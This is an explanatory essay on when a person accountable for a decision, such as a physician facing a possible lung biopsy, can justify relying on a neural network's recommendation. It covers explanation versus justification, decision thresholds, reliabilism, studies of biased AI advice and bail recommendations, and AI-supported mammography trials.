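# Relying on a Neural Network's Recommendation When You Must Answer for the Decision

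## What does it mean to justify relying on a neural network's recommendation?

A deep neural network is a computer model with many layers of numerical weights, which a training program sets by working through examples. Hospitals use these networks to help diagnose disease, and banks use them to evaluate loans. The output is often a recommendation, which names an action for a person to accept or reject, whereas a prescription takes effect unless someone stops it. A person who accepts a recommendation may later have to defend the decision to a patient, a review board or a court.

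Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey for newcomers to the field, ask how a person who is accountable for a decision can trust a network's recommendation and justify using it. Their answer is that trust and justification "can hardly be achieved" unless the user has a satisfactory explanation of the process that led to the recommendation. They imagine a medical system that predicts whether a patient has a terminal illness, and they want it to supply a rationale that both physician and patient can understand. Trust, they write, rests on a rationale with four marks:

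- it is easy to interpret;
- the user can relate to it;
- it connects the decision with the context of the choice or with the user's earlier experience;
- it reflects the intermediate steps of the user's own thinking.

Ras and colleagues propose this in their introduction and cite no experiment for the four marks. The marks concern how well a rationale suits its user. They don't require the rationale to describe the network accurately or the recommended action to be good, so a familiar, plausible but false story could have all four. In a separate discussion of the quality of explanations, the survey reports a big gap between how useful explanations seem and how useful they are.

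Ras and colleagues' answer therefore makes two claims that need separate tests. Experiments can check what leads people to trust a recommendation, but what entitles them to rely on it is partly a philosophical question. Reliabilists, for instance, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands the process. On that view, a good track record might justify relying on a recommendation, as Ras and colleagues think explanation does.

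### How a network arrives at an output

Suppose a chest physician has a patient with a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan that may be cancer. A neural network processes the scan and the patient's record, estimates a 15% chance that the nodule is cancer, and recommends a biopsy, which here means taking a tissue sample with a needle through the chest wall. The physician decides whether to follow the recommendation. She will have to answer for that decision if the needle collapses a lung, or if she forgoes the biopsy and leaves a cancer to grow.

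The scan enters the network as a long list of brightness values, and the record as numbers such as age and years of smoking. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. In symbols, a layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the weights and b the constants. (Networks for images typically reuse one small grid of weights at every position, but the arithmetic is the same.) Each layer's results become the next layer's input. The last layer produces a single score z, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. A score of about −1.73 gives the physician's 15%. A final step, usually a cut-off that the developers choose, turns 15% into "biopsy".

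A training program, rather than a person, sets the individual weights. It compares the network's outputs for past patients with their known diagnoses, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

Some models let the physician find her reasons by looking up the weights, but a neural network does not. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) counts logistic regression among the models that a person versed in machine learning can follow. A logistic regression for lung nodules would have one weight for diameter, one for years of smoking, and so on. If the weight on diameter were 0.1 per millimetre, each extra millimetre would add 0.1 to the score for every patient, and the physician could ask whether that makes medical sense. A weight deep inside a neural network multiplies the output of a unit that has no name.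 Its effect also varies from patient to patient, because units whose totals fall below zero pass nothing on. With the full list of weights, she could recompute the 15% exactly and still not know whether the nodule's ragged edge affected it.

In 2018 experiments reviewed by Ras and colleagues, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found only a weak association between the internal filters of image networks and concepts people can name, though it was stronger in deeper layers. Users therefore normally get a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes for a model that people cannot read directly. For a scan, this is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the regions that the method scores as important for the output. Ras and colleagues warn that practitioners can interpret the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know the method behind it.

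### Believing, relying and deciding

The physician has to justify her belief in the output, her reliance on the recommendation in this case, and the biopsy itself. Good grounds for one may not justify the others.

Suppose the hospital has checked the network on several thousand past patients, and about 15 in 100 of the nodules it scored near 15% turned out to be cancer. That is a good reason to believe the network's estimate. But this patient has severe emphysema, which makes a collapsed lung more likely, and the cut-off behind the recommendation doesn't account for emphysema, so the physician can accept the 15% estimate and still be wrong to act on the recommendation.

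In a different version of the case, nobody has tested the network on the type of scanner this hospital uses, so relying on it would be careless. But an older scan shows that the nodule has doubled in volume in eight months, and the patient is fit and wants to know what it is. Those facts alone may well justify the biopsy, even though they don't justify relying on the network.

In the second case, the physician didn't need the network, since she would have done the biopsy without it. For the network to be useful, some of her justification has to depend on its output. Justifying a biopsy is hard when there is no older scan, her own reading of the images leaves her undecided, and the network's recommendation is the main reason to do one.

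### Explanation and justification

An explanation here is information about why the network gave its output. A justification consists of the reasons that make it right to believe the output or act on it. Philosophers make a similar distinction about human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it.

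The same can happen in the clinic. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that the output depended on the nodule's ragged edge, a recognised warning sign, but the patient has told the physician that she would refuse treatment whatever the biopsy found. The explanation is true, but the biopsy would expose her to a risk for no benefit. Or suppose a heatmap of the fast-growing nodule highlights its edge, when the output actually depended on a label that the scanner prints in the corner of the image. That explanation is false, but the biopsy is still the right decision because of the nodule's growth.

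True explanations matter to justification, but indirectly. If the physician learned that the output depended on the corner label, she would lose a reason to believe the 15%. If she learned that it depended on the edge, she would have some evidence that the network responds to relevant features. Either way, she would still have to weigh the finding against everything else she knows about the patient. A 15% chance is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of the biopsy but can be defeated by stronger reasons.

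Górski bases an argument about credit scoring on this distinction. He borrows two terms from the philosophy of science, the context of discovery, meaning how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the grounds that support it. He observes that no one expects a judge to publish the firing patterns of her neurons, yet technical explanations of networks often offer roughly that. He argues that a refused borrower should get the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, joined in an argument that the borrower and a supervisory body can follow. He also draws a comparison with expert witnesses. Polish courts seldom depart from an expert's opinion, although they are not bound by it, but their reasons must go beyond stating that an expert has decided the matter.

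By that standard, "the network recommended it" is no more adequate from the physician than "the expert said so" is from a judge. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge can question an expert witness about her reasons and the physician has no comparable way to question a network. Separating the two contexts as cleanly as Górski does is also risky. A bank could follow a score blindly and then have someone write respectable-sounding grounds for each refusal. The borrower would receive the kind of justification he asks for, without any assurance that those grounds had played a part in the decision.

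Much of the literature does not separate the two ideas. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects published definitions of explainability. One requires enough information to reconstruct why a system made a prediction, while another requires only that the system justify why it presented the recommendation. The physician could have either without the other. The difference is harder to overlook in law. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that legal decisions need normative justifications that are open to challenge and revision, and that generic feature-importance scores do not provide them.

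Suppose the scan belonged to a different patient because of a filing error no one could have noticed. Philosophers disagree about whether the physician would still have been justified in doing the biopsy. The Stanford entry gives the example of a host who serves guests a cake without knowing that someone has poisoned it. Objectivists say serving it was unjustified because only the facts count. Perspectivists say it was justified because what a person has reason to do depends on what she knows and believes. The dispute matters to people who must answer for decisions, because those who review a decision usually know how it turned out, while the person who made it did not.

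### Trust, reliance and responsibility

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, treats trust as the attitude that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation, and reliance as observable behaviour. The physician trusts the network if she expects it to help her judge nodules correctly, even when she overrules it. She relies on it if she books the biopsy because the network recommended one, even if she has misgivings but lacks the time for a second opinion.

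A trust questionnaire is a poor guide to whether people will follow an AI's recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on trust scales correlated only moderately with their tendency to follow the recommendation (r = .425), leaving about 82% of the variation unexplained. The paper also reports negative correlations within its separate experimental conditions, so even the moderate figure is hard to rely on.

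Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance as following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These definitions suit tasks with known correct answers, but they need care in the physician's case. If the 15% is accurate, 85 of every 100 such patients have no cancer, so a benign result does not show that the recommendation was wrong, or that she was wrong to follow it. Someone has to define what counts as a right recommendation at the time of the decision, and that depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary needle biopsy.

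Someone is accountable if they can be blamed, sanctioned or held liable. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) argues that a person is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, when the forum can request information about what they did, discuss it with them and sanction them. He holds that there is no accountability without the power to sanction. The physician is accountable because her hospital's review board can request the patient's file, question her about it and suspend her.

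Answerability is the ability to give others the reasons that justify a decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, gives a demanding version of it, which it calls accountability. A decision-maker must supply the decision, a record of how it follows from the inputs, the assumptions behind it, and the conditions that would reverse it. The physician would meet this standard if she could tell the board that she chose a biopsy because of the nodule's size and edge, that she assumed the patient could safely stop taking blood thinners for a few days, and that she would have decided differently if an old scan had shown that the nodule hadn't grown for years.

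Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, says that a decision is attributable to a person, or is her own, when it reflects her value judgements. His example is Susan, a recruiter who follows a ranking tool without understanding how it weighs experience against education or a commitment to diversity. Her choice of candidate therefore expresses priorities that she never endorsed. The physician's decision to biopsy is attributable to her if it reflects her own view of how many unnecessary biopsies are worth doing to catch one cancer early.

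Someone can bear one of these forms of responsibility without another. Zeiser notes that a person who relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain her decision and still deserve blame for negligence. She would then be accountable without being answerable, which is the position that Ras and colleagues want explanations to prevent. Zeiser demands more for attributability, requiring Susan to have had some insight into what the tool favours even if her values happen to match the tool's. This requirement seems too strict, because a physician who follows a national guideline without knowing what trade-off its committee made would also fail it, and few people would say that her decisions are not hers. Zeiser can reply that attributability comes in degrees, and that a guideline committee can publish its trade-off for the physician to read and reject. Whether she could read and reject the network's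 trade-off depends on what its developers disclose about the step from 15% to "biopsy".

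## What must be explained when a system recommends an action instead of prescribing it?

Ras and colleagues write that when medical treatment or a large sum of money is at stake, people want an AI to suggest an action with reasonable evidence instead of merely prescribing one. They leave open what counts as reasonable evidence. That depends on how much of the decision the system leaves to a person, and on who that person is.

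### From a finding to an automatic action

The physician's hospital could set up the same network in five ways. The software could show her only the 15%, a descriptive output. It could list a biopsy, a repeat scan in three months and no further action, without ranking them. Some designers add the evidence for and against each option but still give no advice. It could recommend the biopsy, as in the example so far. It could prescribe one by booking the procedure, which goes ahead unless she cancels it. Or it could act automatically, for instance by sending the patient an appointment without any clinician reviewing the case.

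The American Medical Association (AMA) draws similar lines in the code set that US clinicians use to report their services. The AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* explains that assistive software detects relevant data without drawing conclusions, while augmentative software analyses or quantifies the data but leaves a clinician to interpret them. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I the software offers options, and a clinician must act to implement one. At Level II it initiates an option and gives the clinician an alert or a chance to override it. At Level III it initiates treatment, and a clinician who objects must act to contest it. The levels correspond roughly to recommendation, prescription and automatic action. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens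 AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* announced a 2026 revision that kept this core structure.

A prescribed biopsy goes ahead if the physician does nothing, but a recommended one does not. This difference affects who needs an explanation and when.

| Output | Who makes the final judgement | Who needs an explanation, and when | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive finding | The physician, who also works out the options | The physician, while she assesses the patient | What the figure measures and how accurate it is for patients like this one |
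| List of options | The physician, among the options listed | The physician, before she chooses | Why these options are on the list and what the list omits |
| Recommended action | The physician, who accepts or rejects it | The physician, before she accepts or rejects it | The evidence in this case, the alternatives, the uncertainty, the missing information and the values behind the advice |
| Prescription | Those who approved the rule, unless someone intervenes | The approving committee beforehand, auditors afterwards, and the physician while she can still cancel | The rule's scope, validation and exceptions |
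| Automatic action | Those who approved the rule | The committee beforehand, auditors and the patient afterwards | The same, and how anyone would discover and reverse an error |

### Who answers for a prescription

Suppose a hospital committee decides to have the software book a biopsy for every nodule with a cancer risk above 10%. It is approving a policy for thousands of patients, most of whom it will never hear about. It needs to know which patients and scanners the rule covers, how the network performed on past cases, and who should be exempt, such as people who have said they would refuse treatment. Auditors later need the same information, along with the results. A heatmap of one patient's scan would help neither group much.

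Auditing is harder when the output decides what happens next. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) warn against confusing prediction with prescription, by which they mean any use of a prediction to decide how someone is treated. Anyone can check a predicted house price against the sale price. When a bank or a court uses a prediction to decide on a loan or bail, they argue, there is no independent truth outside the decision, so an explanation becomes paramount. A bank can see which of its borrowers default, so this claim goes too far, but the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. An auditor therefore has to ask how the developers handled the missing outcomes, which an explanation of a single refusal would not reveal.

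Others besides the committee may have to answer for a prescription. In 2006 two Philadelphia hospitals began testing software that blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with it. To override the block, clinicians had to take an extra step, usually calling the pharmacy. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. After six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had received a drug they needed too late, although none was harmed. The software applied a fixed rule, but a neural network would pose the same difficulty. The rule was sensible for most patients but delayed treatment for a few, and the clinicians treating them were best placed to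 notice. Those clinicians needed to know when the rule did not fit and how to override it quickly.

As Zeiser points out, a manager may take the blame for an employee's decision without having made it. Similarly, the physician may deserve blame for letting a prescribed biopsy go ahead, even though the committee made the judgement behind it. She must be able to explain why she did not treat this patient as an exception, but not why the committee chose the rule. She therefore needs the list of exceptions and enough time to cancel the biopsy. If the hospital expects her to reassess every booking from scratch, however, she needs everything she would need to evaluate a recommendation.

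The hospital must still justify its choice of network when the network only recommends an action. The physician can't test it on several thousand past patients herself, so she depends on someone else to have done that. A recommendation requires the same validation as a prescription, plus information about her own patient.

Few studies directly compare recommending with prescribing. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 11 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and showed them mock-up alerts about changing an infected patient's intravenous fluid. Ten preferred an opt-in alert, which changes the fluid order only if the clinician agrees, to an opt-out alert, which the clinician has to decline. One nurse said the opt-in version let a clinician stop and consider which fluid was better for the patient.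 The two versions also differed in their wording, everyone saw the pairs of mock-ups in the same order, and several of the researchers worked on the trial the alert came from. The interviews therefore give some idea of what clinicians prefer, but they cannot show which version leads to better decisions.

### From 15% to "biopsy"

An explanation of the 15% would tell the physician nothing about why 15% is enough for a biopsy. Decision analysts have a simple rule for that step. Let p be the probability of cancer, B the net benefit of a biopsy to a patient who has cancer, and H the harm of a biopsy to a patient who does not. The expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H, so a biopsy is worth doing if

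pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(H + B).

Suppose the developers judged that a needed biopsy does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm. The ratio H:B is then 1:9 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The patient's 15% is above it, so the software recommends a biopsy. If the developers had chosen 1:4, the threshold would have been 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the software would have recommended against a biopsy.

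Suppose 100 patients have the same 15% estimate, and 15 of them have cancer. At a ratio of 1:9, a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a biopsy that finds cancer does 9 units of good, so biopsying all 100 patients does 135 units of good and 85 of harm. At 1:4, it does 60 units of good and the same 85 of harm. The scan, the network's weights and the 15% estimate are identical in both cases, so explaining them does not explain the recommendation.

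The physician can also use the formula in reverse. At 15%, harm and benefit balance when B is 85/15 times H, or about 5.7 times H. If the estimate is sound and the only alternative is to do nothing, she should follow the recommendation if she thinks the benefit of one needed biopsy outweighs the harm of 5.7 needless ones. She can discuss that judgment with the patient, and neither needs to understand the network to make it.

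*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a checklist used in Kentucky bail decisions, which gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of being rearrested or missing court. Court officers told the judge whether the total counted as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which meant anyone with fewer than 14 points. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The law did not change the scoring. A judge would have learned little from a defendant's points about why the state was recommending release, because the recommendation reflected how lenient the legislature wanted judges to be.

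### What could change the physician's mind

The other information the physician needs matters because it could change p, H or B, or add another option to the comparison.

The physician needs the evidence behind the 15%, such as the nodule's diameter, its ragged edge and the patient's years of smoking, so that she can check it against the scan and the record. US rules on medical software also take into account whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. She needs this evidence before she decides, in a form short enough to use. In the Emory interviews, seven of the 11 clinicians preferred an alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the supporting study, and two wanted a brief message with a link. A nurse wanted a short version on the ward and the studies for when she had time. Linking to a study is useful, but the study supports the general policy. It can show that a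 treatment helps a certain type of patient without showing whether the physician's own patient is one of them.

Of the 57 clinicians Darla and colleagues surveyed, 75% said they would trust an AI's advice about a stable patient, but only 44% said so for a critically ill one. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. But clinicians are likely to have the least time when patients are sickest, so a long explanation would be useless in an emergency even if it made the advice transparent.

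She needs to know how uncertain the 15% is. Suppose the true rate of cancer for nodules like this one could be anywhere from 8% to 25%. If the threshold is 10%, a better estimate might reverse the recommendation, but if it is 5%, the recommendation would stand across the whole range. She can't tell whether the uncertainty matters without knowing the threshold, which is another reason to disclose the threshold.

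The physician also needs to know what the calculation left out. If the patient's severe emphysema doubles the harm of a needless biopsy, the ratio goes from 1:9 to 2:9 and the threshold rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%, so a biopsy at 15% is no longer worth doing. The developers have to disclose this omission because it is in the threshold, not in the reading of the scan, and a heatmap could not reveal it.

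Finally, she needs to know which alternatives the software considered. The formula compares a biopsy only with doing nothing. But suppose the hospital could repeat the scan in three months and biopsy only the nodules that had grown, and that this would keep 80% of the benefit and cause a tenth of the needless harm. For 100 patients at a ratio of 1:9, immediate biopsies produce 135 − 85 = 50 units of net benefit, while waiting produces 108 − 8.5 = 99.5. A biopsy could then be better than doing nothing, as the software recommended, and still have only about half the net benefit of waiting.

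### Whose values?

Zeiser calls any system that names an action "prescriptive", so his argument applies to what this example calls recommendations. He argues that such a system presupposes an aim, a set of acceptable means and a way of weighing side effects against benefits. In medicine, people often agree on the aim but disagree about side effects, and near the end of life they may disagree about the aim as well. Zeiser says there is an "attributability gap" when these values significantly influence a decision without the user's endorsement, as in the case of Susan the recruiter.

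By that definition, the gap varies from patient to patient. At 15%, the developers' choice between 1:9 and 1:4 determines whether the patient has a biopsy. At 60%, both ratios lead to a biopsy, so the hidden ratio makes no difference if the physician follows the recommendation. Disclosing the values matters most for patients near the threshold, and she is also most likely to want advice about them.

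Zeiser considers three ways to keep decisions attributable to the people who make them. Developers can reveal a system's values so that users can endorse or reject them, let users adjust those values, or build systems that supply only descriptive information and leave the weighing to the user.

In the physician's case, the developers could easily reveal the values by publishing the ratio of 1:9. Revealing them is much harder when a network has learned to recommend by imitating people. Zeiser's example is a neural network that predicts which therapies physicians would choose for breast cancer patients, so that each predicted probability can serve as a recommendation score. Nobody entered a ratio of harm to benefit into this network. Whatever past physicians thought about side effects is spread across its weights, along with their habits and their fear of complaints. Zeiser is cautious about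 using explanation methods to recover these values. A heatmap shows which region affected the output, but the user still has to judge whether that influence was reasonable. Where possible, he prefers a model that its users can interpret from the start. A hospital could also avoid much of the problem by using a network that predicts outcomes, such as cancer, and choosing the threshold separately.

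Letting the physician adjust the ratio would make the decision more clearly hers, but it is not obvious that she should set it, because the patient bears the risk of a collapsed lung or an untreated cancer. Zeiser cites McDougall, who wants medical AI to be flexible about values so that treatment can follow the patient's priorities. Zeiser treats this concern as separate from the decision-maker's agency, while accepting that a good physician helps patients reach decisions that fit their goals. The two concerns can conflict. A physician who sets the ratio to suit her own dislike of complications would own the decision in Zeiser's sense but might still be deciding badly. She should instead be able to endorse a procedure in which the patient's priorities set the ratio.

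The hospital could leave the weighing to the physician by removing the word "biopsy" and showing only the 15%. Zeiser agrees that this removes the most obvious problem, but he denies that descriptive outputs are free of values. Developers decide what a system should predict, which data to collect, and whether the system must be equally accurate for different groups. He cites Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on the faces of darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. For lung nodules, developers have to decide whether a tumour that grows too slowly to cause harm counts as cancer. If it does, the percentages go up, and more patients exceed whatever threshold the physician sets.

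The objection applies to more than AI. Physicians who rely on published trials also accept other people's choices about what to measure, and Zeiser concedes that some outsourcing of this kind is unavoidable. He thinks machine learning may be worse because developers often make such choices by intuition rather than by a formal method. That problem calls for better documentation of how the developers defined and sampled cancer cases, and is not a reason for the system to display the word "biopsy" again.

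### Flags and recommendations in practice

Removing the recommendation might also change how much influence an AI has. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) with 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts, recruited mainly through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it described him as Muslim or left out his religion.

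One group received no AI advice. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model, phrased either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). To create the biased model, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 2,000 short sentences, after which it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. Adam and colleagues call the recommendation "prescriptive", but participants could ignore it and nothing happened unless they acted, so the experiment compared recommending with describing and did not test prescription.

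The table gives their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, if participants would call the police for half of the Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call them for about 61% of the African-American men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p ≤ 0.05).

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
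|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Group size (clinicians / non-experts)* | 102 / 108 | 87 / 114 | 90 / 103 | 80 / 94 | 79 / 97 |
| Clinicians: man African-American | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: man Muslim | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: man African-American | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: man Muslim | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: AI suggested police | – | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
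| Non-experts: AI suggested police | – | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. Both groups became biased when they received recommendations from the biased model, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Flags from the same model had no such effect. This may be because participants tended to follow recommendations to call the police, while flags influenced them much less (last two rows).

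The evidence that flags weaken the AI's influence is strong, but the evidence that they prevent bias is more mixed. This is because the researchers analysed each group separately, and finding a significant result in one group but not in another does not prove that the two differ. For clinicians and race, the 95% confidence intervals are 1.06 to 2.25 with biased recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags, which overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. The contrast is clearer for religion, especially among non-experts.

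Weaker influence also has both benefits and drawbacks. Flags from the unbiased model had no significant effect on non-experts either, so flags may have protected them from bad advice only by being easy to ignore. Clinicians responded to the unbiased flags but not to the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police so often. Their analysis measures how often people called the police, not how often that was the right decision, so it cannot show that flags lead to more appropriate reliance.

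The flag also mentioned violence, the one fact that participants were supposed to base their decision on, while the recommendation gave no reason. Participants may have resisted the biased flags because they were not told what to do, or because the flags indicated what to check. The experiment did not include a recommendation with a reason, which would help to separate these possibilities.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race or religion outright may have put participants on their guard and kept the experiment from detecting some of their biases. A name, an accent or a photograph might have had a different effect. The participants also made their choices online, about invented callers, and the researchers had to discard 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts.

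Replications of the experiment are hard to find, but Albright studied the same comparison in real decisions. Many Kentucky judges already knew defendants' risk levels when the 2011 law added its recommendation. Using about 131,000 cases, Albright compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Another provision of the law may have caused part of that rise by requiring judges to consider risk levels that some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

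A further test covered people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the risk level added almost no information, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because they could share the blame if a defendant they released reoffended.

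## Can a track record justify reliance without an explanation?

According to Albright, Kentucky judges followed the state's recommendation partly because it let them share the blame, which is a reason to follow it whether or not it is right. Evidence that a system's recommendations usually turn out well would be a better reason, and people can collect it without explaining how the system works. If that evidence is enough to justify relying on a system, Ras and colleagues are wrong to make justification depend on an explanation.

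### The case for reliability

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, suggest that most people who use machine learning are already reliabilists without knowing it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher both believe they are looking at a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but only the expert is justified, because she has a dependable way of recognising birds and the novice is guessing. The expert may be unable to explain how she recognises them. If she is justified anyway, it is hard to see why a physician should have to follow a network's arithmetic before relying on it.

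Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops this idea into a theory he calls computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. Durán means a tendency to be right across a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A run of past successes is therefore evidence of reliability, but it isn't the same thing. He groups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

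- **Technical performance.** For the lung network, this would include its error rate on past patients, the way its developers collected and cleaned their data, and the history of success or failure of the methods they used.
- **Computer-based scientific practice.** This covers how far the algorithm draws on expert knowledge and established science, for instance whether chest specialists helped to define what the network should count as cancer.
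- **Social construction of reliability.** Other researchers debate the results, test them and try to replicate them.

No single indicator guarantees reliability, and the importance of each varies from case to case. To show the danger of relying on accuracy alone, Durán uses a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that nobody could be justified in calling a man a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about. He also doubts that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more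 varied set of photographs, and that doubt alone would lead a strict reliabilist to the same conclusion.

It is less clear whether an algorithm must draw on established science to be reliable. Durán calls this second type of indicator necessary, but he also allows an exception. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Durán imagines a version of the system that only found patterns in data. He says researchers should not accept its proposal on its own, but could accept it once clinical trials had shown that the drug worked and the researchers had fitted the proposal into what they know about the disease.

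In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, so the most important task is to test carefully whether a treatment works (quoted in Theunissen and Browning, 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*). He warns that patients suffer when people value explanations above such tests. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, cite London when they discuss paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* adds the examples of general anaesthetics, whose mechanism was unknown for many years, and common antidepressants.

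The drug comparison sets a higher standard than it may seem to, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug. Checking a network's predictions against old records does not measure what happens when doctors use the network. Durán discusses a network that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, as do Theunissen and Browning. The prediction was accurate for past patients because hospitals had given those with asthma extra care. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send such patients home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. Counting correct predictions could not have revealed this danger, but a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have.

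### Trials in breast-cancer screening

The best trial evidence on AI of this kind comes from mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a neural network gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

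Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They compared interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen but before the next one is due. A screening method that misses more cancers should lead to more of them. The table combines figures from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the clinical reference service epocrates, and an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

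| MASAI result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers, about 82 women against 93, was too small to be. It was still enough to show that the AI-supported method was not appreciably worse. Even the rise in detection took a long time to establish. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could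 still have been due to chance (p = 0.052).

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes PRAIM, a larger but less rigorous study of about 463,000 women in the German screening programme. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, so the women screened with and without it may have differed in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for some of these differences. The cancer detection rate was about 18% higher with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was about 20% higher.

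Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not always better. The European panel notes that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence, and neither study measured deaths. As of early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

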